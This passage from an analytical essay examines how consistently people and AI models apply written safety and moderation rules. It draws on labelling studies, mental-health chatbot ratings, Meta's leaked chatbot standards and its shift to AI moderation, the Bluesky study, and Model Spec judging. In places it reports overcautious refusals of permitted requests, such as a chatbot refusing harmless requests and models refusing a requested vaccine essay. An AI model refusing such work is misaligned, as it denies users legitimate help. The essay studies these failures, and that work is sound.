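*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) is the closest comparison, because its safety rule has an exception that depends on what the answer does. Two annotators had to count a discussion of a dangerous action as safe unless the answer recommended or normalised it. Their kappa for this judgement on 45 answers was 0.66, slightly below the 0.71 they reached on whether an answer acknowledged conflicting evidence. The exception evidently did not make agreement collapse, but annotators could apply it from the answer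 alone, without guessing at anyone's motives.

Experts also disagree about difficult answers. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that these clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If half the answers had been desirable, that would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. OpenAI used challenging conversations, so agreement on everyday ones could be higher.

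### What detailed rules achieve

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, reports the highest agreement on a safety judgement with case-by-case rules. Two annotators judged each log of an agent's actions against a safety criterion written for that case. They disagreed on 6 of 216 logs, or about 3%. Researchers can write a criterion for every case in a test, but not for each of the millions of conversations a chatbot has every day.

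Two studies of mental health chatbots show how much the form of the rules may matter. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. They worked from written descriptions of every point on a five-point scale and attended a 90-minute session to align their standards. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and their answers determined a rating on each of five aspects of safety.

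| | Psychiatrists with five-point scales | Clinicians with a 30-item form |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single answers | 90 conversations |
| Ratings per answer or conversation | 8 | 5 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all ratings together | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The form probably accounts for some of this gap, because it asks clinicians to look for particular behaviour instead of deciding how much empathy deserves a 4. But the clinicians also had the advantage of working for the same company, and the researchers checked their agreement and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. The answers the psychiatrists rated may also have varied less in quality, in which case even small differences between raters can push alpha close to zero.

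The psychiatrists often disagreed in a consistent way, as their scores for boundaries and ethical disclaimers show. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, Expert C said that a high score required the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy.

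Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. The psychiatrists may never agree about what a good chatbot should do, but a written rule could still settle how they score it. For example, the form Bentley and colleagues used counts a reminder of the AI's limitations as best practice and omitting one as suboptimal, which is closer to Expert C's view. If Expert A followed that rule, the two experts would probably give much more similar scores without either changing their mind.

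Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strictest psychiatrist applied a coherent philosophy across all the qualities, partly because the same person gave the highest scores for potential harm. However, they first describe 5 as the best score on every scale and later treat a high harm score as a sign of danger. If the first description is right, this psychiatrist saw the least danger, and the argument is weaker.

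The psychiatrists' scores differed more for answers about suicidal thoughts than for answers about ADHD, even though the researchers considered the ADHD guidelines less prescriptive. Scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD, a small but statistically significant difference. Perhaps clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk when a mistake could be fatal, however clear the guidelines are.

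A detailed form can also make disagreements larger. Bentley and colleagues write that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, counting every rating on which at least one of the three dissented. Compared in pairs, the clinicians disagreed about 17% of the time (229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings). In 27.5% of those disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm", the best and worst ratings available.

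The scoring rule may explain why the clinicians skipped the middle of the scale. The most serious fault determined the whole rating, so a chatbot that gave excellent advice could still receive the worst rating for not providing a crisis line when one was needed. Two clinicians who disagreed only about whether the user needed one could give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. Disagreement was highest, at 34%, on whether the chatbot had guided users towards human care, the part of the form that covers crisis lines.

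How often people agree on a score depends on what they are rating. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people gave exactly the same score for an AI agent's helpfulness only 49.6% of the time, and came within one point 68.2% of the time. For the risk of the agent's actions, the figures were 91.5% and 91.7%. When they disagreed about risk, they were almost always at least two points apart, which suggests that they were treating the scale as a choice between safe and dangerous. They agreed on 98.6% of flags for misusing a tool, though this would be easy to achieve if misuse was rare.

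### Guidance that contains the mistake

Meta provides the clearest example of how detailed rules could lead labellers to make the same mistake. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Willison notes that it told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to Global News, which carried the Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

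The document allowed chatbots to engage in romantic roleplay with children, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Meta removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them, and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", PC Gamer reported. Meta did not comment on a guideline that allowed demeaning statements about protected groups.

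A labeller who marked such a roleplay as acceptable would have followed the document but broken Meta's policy, by the company's account. An audit based on the document would have scored the label as correct. Similarly, Meta's training material for content reviewers mistakenly marked a slur for transgender people as "Allow". The leak does not show whether anyone applied the document's examples to real answers or how many labels they affected, so it cannot confirm that labellers made the same mistake as one another.

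Some of Meta's chatbot rules also replaced a judgement about harm with a simple check. For example, a chatbot could invent information as long as it added a disclaimer. Labellers would easily agree on whether a disclaimer was present, but if they followed the rule, they would all accept a dangerous falsehood that had one.

Meta's standards for AI answers set a minimum. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Two labellers could therefore agree that two answers were acceptable and still disagree about which was better.

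Labellers can make the same mistake even without a bad rule, as happened at OpenAI. When labellers there ranked answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some preferred answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The instructions did not cover this point, and these labellers all assumed that the user was in the United States.

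Researchers could test the prediction properly by giving one group of labellers a short policy and a comparable group a detailed one, then having an independent policy team check each group's unanimous labels. If the prediction is right, the group with the detailed policy would agree more often, but some of its unanimous labels would be wrong because the labellers had all read the rules too literally.

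### Too little context and too much

In *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), context had a large and statistically significant effect on whether people considered harmful-looking requests safe. The benchmark paired each of 450 requests with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each version, according to AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

This does not show that people disagree more when the context is missing. If everyone assumes the worst about a request without context, they will agree with one another and may all be wrong. Something like this happened with the Argentine poem, when two Meta reviewers who saw only one of its eight images both decided to remove it. Researchers could test whether missing context increases disagreement by giving the requests to some people with context and to others without it, then comparing how often people within each group disagree.

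Safety labellers can usually see the user's prompt, but this creates another problem. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a bad answer from a chatbot. Each conversation had labels from 123 people and a reference label from safety experts.

People often cannot explain their own decisions accurately, so the researchers did not rely on asking labellers why they disagreed. Instead, they used software to list what was present in each conversation, such as a user asking for advice or a model changing the subject. For each labeller, they then found a short set of rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe. One rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim and the model changes the subject. They compared each set with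 the rules that best fitted the experts' labels.

| What some labellers called unsafe | The experts' label | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A safe answer to a harmful user | Safe | The labeller judged the whole conversation instead of the answer |
| An answer that changed the subject without objecting | Safe | The policy did not say whether this was enough |
| A follow-up question about a harmful topic | Safe | The policy did not cover the case clearly |

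The first cause calls for clearer task instructions, and the other two call for a more precise policy. A simple count of disagreements would not have distinguished the three causes. It would also have made it easy to blame missing context, although the first group of labellers erred by giving too much weight to context they had.

One limit of the method is that a rule can predict someone's labels without being the reason for them. Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on labels from language models, whose instructions they could control, and recovered the differences they had introduced, but they could not check it this way on people.

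Some context is unavailable to the chatbot as well as to the people labelling its outputs. Expert C told Jafari and colleagues that raters could not know how isolated a user was or whom that user might consult. A platform could show its reviewers all eight images of a poem, but labellers cannot look up facts that the user never typed. The policy can only set how cautious a chatbot should be when those facts are missing.

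### Labels made under old rules

After a safety rule changes, labels given to AI outputs under the old rule may stay in a training set and keep shaping new models. In content moderation, once Meta changes a rule, its reviewers can apply the new version to the next post, and most old removals don't affect their later decisions.

In OpenAI research from 2024, Mu and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward model based on outdated safety data, and the chatbot refused too many harmless requests. When they added rules from the current policy directly to the training, these refusals fell by 10% and the chatbot also became safer. They warn that correcting human labels may mean discarding data or collecting it again, which takes much longer than editing a written instruction for an automated grader.

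Rule changes also make measurements harder to compare over time. OpenAI uses detailed guides to define signs of mental distress and good responses to them, and it warned in 2025 that later results may not be comparable because these guides keep changing. It estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a figure this small, a slightly broader definition could double the estimate without any change in the users. Meta's estimate of nudity on Instagram rose by about half when, Meta said, it had changed reviewer training and workflows.

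Meta could delete the passages on children from its chatbot standards within days. But if contractors had already labelled answers under those passages, deleting the text would not have corrected the labels. Meta could find those labels only if it had recorded which version of the standards applied to each one.

### Who supplies the correct answer

In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the researchers independently checked 152 labels from an automated grader, half of them "safe" and half "unsafe". They mostly accepted the "safe" labels but disagreed with each other about the "unsafe" ones, which illustrates how much a reported accuracy can depend on one person.

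| Person used as the reference | "Unsafe" labels rejected | "Safe" labels rejected | Grader's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 7 of 76 | 1 of 76 | 95% |
| Second researcher | 5 of 76 | 0 of 76 | 97% |
| Third researcher | 15 of 76 | 3 of 76 | 88% |

The accuracy figures are calculated from the counts. In the same set of labels, the second researcher counted 5 mistakes and the third counted 18. All three researchers wrote the paper together, so outsiders might have disagreed with one another even more.

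Experts' labels are also judgements. In the conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied, a labeller who thought a chatbot should correct a false claim rather than change the subject would have been marked wrong when compared with the experts. The researchers thought the labeller's view had merit because the policy did not settle the question.

The choice of reference matters much less when the possible references agree. Bentley and colleagues compared an automated grader with the majority of the three clinicians (alpha 0.81) and with the psychologist among them (alpha 0.80). The psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of the 113 cases where the clinicians split two to one, so the two references were nearly identical.

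Researchers can also make accuracy look better by leaving out the cases that people disagree about. *LPS-Bench* dropped six logs from a set of 216 because its annotators had disagreed on them, which left no clear reference label. Removing so few made little difference. The same policy would have removed 36% of the Puzzler answers in *CourtGuard*, and any accuracy figure would then have covered only the easier answers.

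Agreement figures also depend on when researchers measure agreement. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts labelled 50 sample answers as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, then discussed the ambiguous ones until they reached a consensus. The paper reports a kappa of 0.74 on items where the experts' first votes had split three ways. Those first votes would have given a kappa of −0.5, so the figure must come from later ones. It may show that discussion brought the experts closer to agreement, but it can't show how often they would have agreed working alone.

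## AI models applying the same written rules

A company could try to end reviewer disagreement by having a language model apply its rulebook to every post. That model might always give the same answer for the same post, but another model with the same rulebook might answer differently. Two models might also agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rules would reject.

### Repeating an answer

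Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word every time. The same post with the same instructions should then nearly always get the same decision.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how well models apply the rules of Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. The models, which could read text and images, judged 4,000 posts using four versions of the policy. The shortest version only defined each label, such as "rude" or "threat", and the longest added the reasons behind the rules and detailed instructions.

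Google's gemma4 gave the same verdict, safe or unsafe, under all four versions of the policy for 95% of 1,000 random posts, and Alibaba's qwen3.5 did so for 96%. Nearly all the posts were harmless, so high overall agreement was likely. But about 50 of gemma4's verdicts changed between versions, and it flagged only about 40 posts with the full policy. The verdict therefore depended on the version for more than half of the posts that gemma4 flagged under any version.

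A model that gives the same answer every time it sees a particular post may still treat similar posts differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, generated more than 1.3 million sentences from templates so they could change the group a sentence mentioned without changing the rest. They asked chatbots for a hate speech score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no verdict, then estimated the score at which each chatbot's verdict changed from no to yes.

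Mistral Large usually counted a sentence about Christians as hate speech if it scored above about 0.4, but the threshold for sentences about Asians was about 0.5. A sentence that scored 0.45 would therefore usually have counted as hate speech if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. Facebook's reviewers had a list of protected traits that treated religion and race equally. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so the uneven treatment broke no rule, but a company would need to check whether it persisted when the models were given the company's own rules.

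### Agreement between models

Fasching and Lelkes also compared seven moderation systems on identical text. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's service averaged 0.957 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.

The same score can lead to different decisions, however. Mistral's service appeared to flag anything above 0.63, while OpenAI's equivalent appeared to flag anything above 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a post that scored 0.5 on both. The models also had no shared definition of hate speech, much like the British crowd workers whom researchers asked only for a personal opinion. The experiment shows that models initially differ in what they treat as hate speech, but a rulebook might still bring them into agreement.

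In the Bluesky study, the models had a rulebook of about 3,000 words and 177 rules. Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but depends less on how common each label is. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, gemma4 and qwen3.5 scored 0.78, which means they chose the same label for roughly 80% of posts. They agreed more often on the other 3,000 posts.

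Adding detailed rules generally raised agreement between models and had a similar effect on the British crowd workers. Adding only the reasons behind the rules had little effect on agreement between models.

Two of the researchers judged the same 1,000 labelled posts and disagreed about whether 163 of them, or 16%, were unsafe. The two models each flagged more than 90% of these posts, so they disagreed about at most about 15% of them. By this measure, the models were at least as consistent as the two researchers, who had practised together and written a shared codebook. However, Meta's public policy is nearly nine times as long as Bluesky's, which leaves more room for two models to rely on different passages.

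### The rules behind a disagreement

Meta's reviewers do not record their reasons, but a company can easily ask a model for its reasons. After each decision on the labelled posts, Majumdar and colleagues told each model to explain the decision briefly and quote the rules it had relied on. About 40% of the 177 rules were never quoted by either model.

When gemma4 and qwen3.5 chose the same label, they also tended to quote the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model quoted each rule was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. It fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels. Some of this drop is to be expected, because a model that labels an image "porn" will naturally quote a different definition from one that labels it "sexual".

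On posts that gemma4 called rude and qwen3.5 called safe, gemma4 more often quoted the definition of rudeness, while qwen3.5 more often quoted the exceptions, which allow harsh criticism and swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. A policy team could use this pattern to find the sentence in the rules that needs work. But the models gave their reasons only after deciding, so the quoted rules may be justifications rather than the cause of the decisions.

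Two of the researchers independently judged which model had better support in the policy. They preferred gemma4's in 51% of the disagreements, and in the remaining 49% they chose qwen3.5's, both or neither. The researchers often disagreed with each other too, with a kappa of 0.25 on the supporting rules and 0.27 on which decision was better.

When gemma4 labeled a post "sexual" and qwen3.5 labeled it "porn", the researchers preferred gemma4's decision 89% of the time. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the researchers agreed with each other on the better decision in only 40% of cases. A company could probably settle the first kind of dispute by choosing the better model or clarifying a definition, but to settle the second, it would first have to decide how much rudeness to allow.

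### Judging answers against a published specification

AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules in a long document called the Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full text to three models from different companies and asked them whether answers from OpenAI's chatbots complied with it.

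Across 5,000 answers, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with Gemini on 72% of answers and with o3 on 68%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Claude found a problem with 48% of the answers, while the other two each found one with about 36%. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the document rather than oversights.

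| The chatbot's answer | Why one model accepted it | Why another model objected |
|---|---|---|
| A homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked | It contained no false statements (o3) | Leaving out established science made it unreliable (Claude) |
| A simplified example of how a bank assesses loans | It was educational and disclosed nothing confidential (Claude) | It gave financial advice without a disclaimer (o3) |
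| A refusal to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in slang and emojis | A chatbot may politely push back against a request that harms the user's interests (Gemini) | Users may have their own material rewritten (Claude) |

Both readings in each row are defensible. Claude was stricter about the curriculum and o3 was stricter about the loan example, so making one model generally more lenient would not have resolved both disputes.

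The number of problems also depends heavily on how a developer combines the judgements. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at scenarios in which five OpenAI models had given very different answers. All five models failed in 9.7% of these scenarios if a majority of the three judges had to object to an answer, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

Models would probably agree more on everyday answers, because the researchers had generated requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Newer models may interpret the document more consistently, but better interpretation alone cannot resolve a conflict between two of its rules. For example, the Model Spec had rules for chatbots to assume good intentions and to avoid risky information, but did not always explain which mattered more when a request might be legitimate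 research.

### Agreement with the people responsible for the rules

Majumdar and colleagues scored the models against their own labels. The table shows how gemma4 did with the full policy.

| 1,000 posts of each type | Unsafe, according to the researchers | Unsafe posts that gemma4 found | gemma4's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 67% | 42% |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 97% | 87% |
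| Unlabelled posts similar to labelled ones | 34.6% | 88% | 75% |
| Posts from verified organisations | 0% | None to find | No flags |

The third row shows an advantage of software. Bluesky had labelled some posts but not other, very similar ones, including hundreds that the researchers considered unsafe. Nobody may have looked at the unlabelled posts. A model can read every post, so it can reduce the inconsistency between similar posts that arises when only some get reviewed.

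The published precision and recall imply that each of the four main models flagged roughly two thirds or more of the posts that Bluesky had labelled but the researchers considered safe. These flags were shared errors by the researchers' standard but correct decisions by Bluesky's. No Bluesky employee supplied reference decisions for the study, so it cannot show whether the models or the researchers misapplied the policy.

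The models may also have worked from different instructions than Bluesky's moderators. The moderators' instructions are not public, so the researchers reconstructed detailed rules from other sources, mainly the documentation of a company whose software labels images for Bluesky. That documentation did not cover rudeness, intolerance or threats, which people at Bluesky judge. The researchers could add only short notes on these categories, and their own disagreements were also concentrated in them.

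Written rules have less effect on a model already trained on different ones. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect unsafe prompts and chatbot answers under a fixed list of harms, flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. When the researchers replaced that list with Bluesky's policy, it still flagged 4%, compared with 2% for Llama 4, the general-purpose model Meta had developed it from.

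Showing models past decisions did not reliably fix this either, although binding precedents had helped people in Chen and Zhang's experiment. When Majumdar and colleagues showed ten models the labelled posts most similar to the one under review, the models wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless random posts. They wrongly flagged 13.6% when shown typical examples of each label instead. This may be because a harmless post looks worse beside the violations it most resembles.

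In a smaller study, *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared an AI system with the professional moderators who had the final say on ten uncivil comments from the news portal AOL. The system either published a comment and sent it to a moderator for checking, or held it until a moderator approved it. It leaned the same way as the moderator on six of the ten comments, but differed on both examples of hate speech.

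The AI system initially published seven of the ten comments and the professionals approved five, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about five. Ten comments are far too few to tell whether the system did better than that. Its decisions to publish were also provisional, so the design allowed for some disagreement. Because only one professional judged each comment, the study cannot show whether two professionals would have agreed more often.

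Barnoy also had data from 863 registered users, whose opinions matched the AI system's decisions 64.7% of the time and the professionals' decisions 54.3% of the time. The users agreed more with the AI system partly because both were lenient, favoring publication of about two thirds of the comments. The users said what they thought should happen rather than applying the site's rules, so their agreement doesn't show that the AI system applied those rules more correctly.

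### Meta's switch to AI review

Meta is making the largest known attempt to replace human reviewers with language models. Its March 2026 announcement emphasised severe violations such as scams. Until then, the company had paid firms such as Accenture to supply reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). OnMSFT reported that people would still design and evaluate the systems and help make high-risk decisions, such as those on account appeals.

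The change has been faster than the "next few years" that Meta announced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about half of human review requests have already been replaced and that the company plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson describes the plan as replacing 90% of review staff, which would be a much bigger change, because handing over 90% of spam decisions, for example, could still leave many people reviewing harassment.

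The Decoder also reports that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, though the company says its reason is quality. In 2025 it claimed only that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. By November 2026 it was claiming more broadly that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, according to a company statement quoted by Harrison Dupré.

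Meta's statement does not include the human error rate. A 13% drop in wrongful removals could mean 87 instead of 100, but the statement omits how many posts the reviewers judged, so the rate can't be calculated. Finding 10% more violations could mean catching 88 out of every 100 instead of 80, or 22 instead of 20. The statement also omits who supplied the reference decisions, which languages and policies the tests covered, and whether the human reviewers were contractors with seconds per post or specialists with more time.

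A lower overall error rate can also hide worse results on some posts. Suppose 90% of reviewers' mistakes were on English posts and 10% on posts in other languages. If AI made 20% fewer mistakes than reviewers in English but 50% more in other languages, total mistakes would still fall by 13%.

Meta's claim and its employees' complaints could both be true. In November several employees told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed legitimate posts. Users had few ways to get these decisions corrected, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Meta replied that people could appeal. An overall figure might miss the problems the employees saw, but they gave no error rate, and the job cuts could have caused some of the trouble even if the AI was no less accurate.

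The same article reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in all of 2025. The increase is consistent with the employees' account, but the group may also have heard about more cases as it became better known, and its count does not separate AI decisions from human ones.

### The same mistake everywhere

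Meta's comparison counts mistakes but does not show how they are distributed. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee told the Guardian that faster automated systems could make mistakes at greater scale. A single model could also repeat a mistake widely because it applies the same reading of a rule everywhere.

Suppose users quote a slur in 10,000 posts to condemn it, which the rules allow, and each human reviewer has a 20% chance of removing such a post by mistake. Reviewers would then be inconsistent, removing about 2,000 of the posts and leaving up the rest, but an author who appealed to another randomly chosen reviewer would have an 80% chance of getting the post back.

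A single model that applied the exception correctly would remove none of the 10,000 posts. One that applied it too narrowly might remove all of them, and every appeal to the same model would fail. Both models would treat users equally and score perfectly on a measure of consistency.

Human reviewers also make shared errors, such as the forty wrong decisions on the Knin cartoon. But each new reviewer was another chance for someone to notice the problem, whereas running the same model forty times at zero temperature adds almost nothing to running it once.

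Companies can also use disagreement as a warning. Facebook's CLARA system, for example, used it to help decide which posts needed another review. A company that relies on one model loses this warning unless it adds a different model or a person. Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between models to find passages of the Model Spec that needed clearer wording or another example.

Different models can still share a mistake. All five OpenAI models in that study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues thought the refusals broke the Model Spec, which said that no topic was off limits and told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. But it also required factual accuracy, so someone else might reasonably call the refusals correct. Comparing the five models with one another would not have revealed the possible mistake.

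Once someone finds a shared error, a company can correct it much faster in a model than in a workforce. It can change the instruction, test it and rerun the model on posts it has already removed. Facebook's reviewers waited four days to hear about the exception for Burt Reynolds's photo. But changing an instruction can alter other decisions, as gemma4's changing verdicts on random posts suggest. The company would therefore have to test each change on a broad set of posts, using reference decisions from people who had not seen the model's answers.
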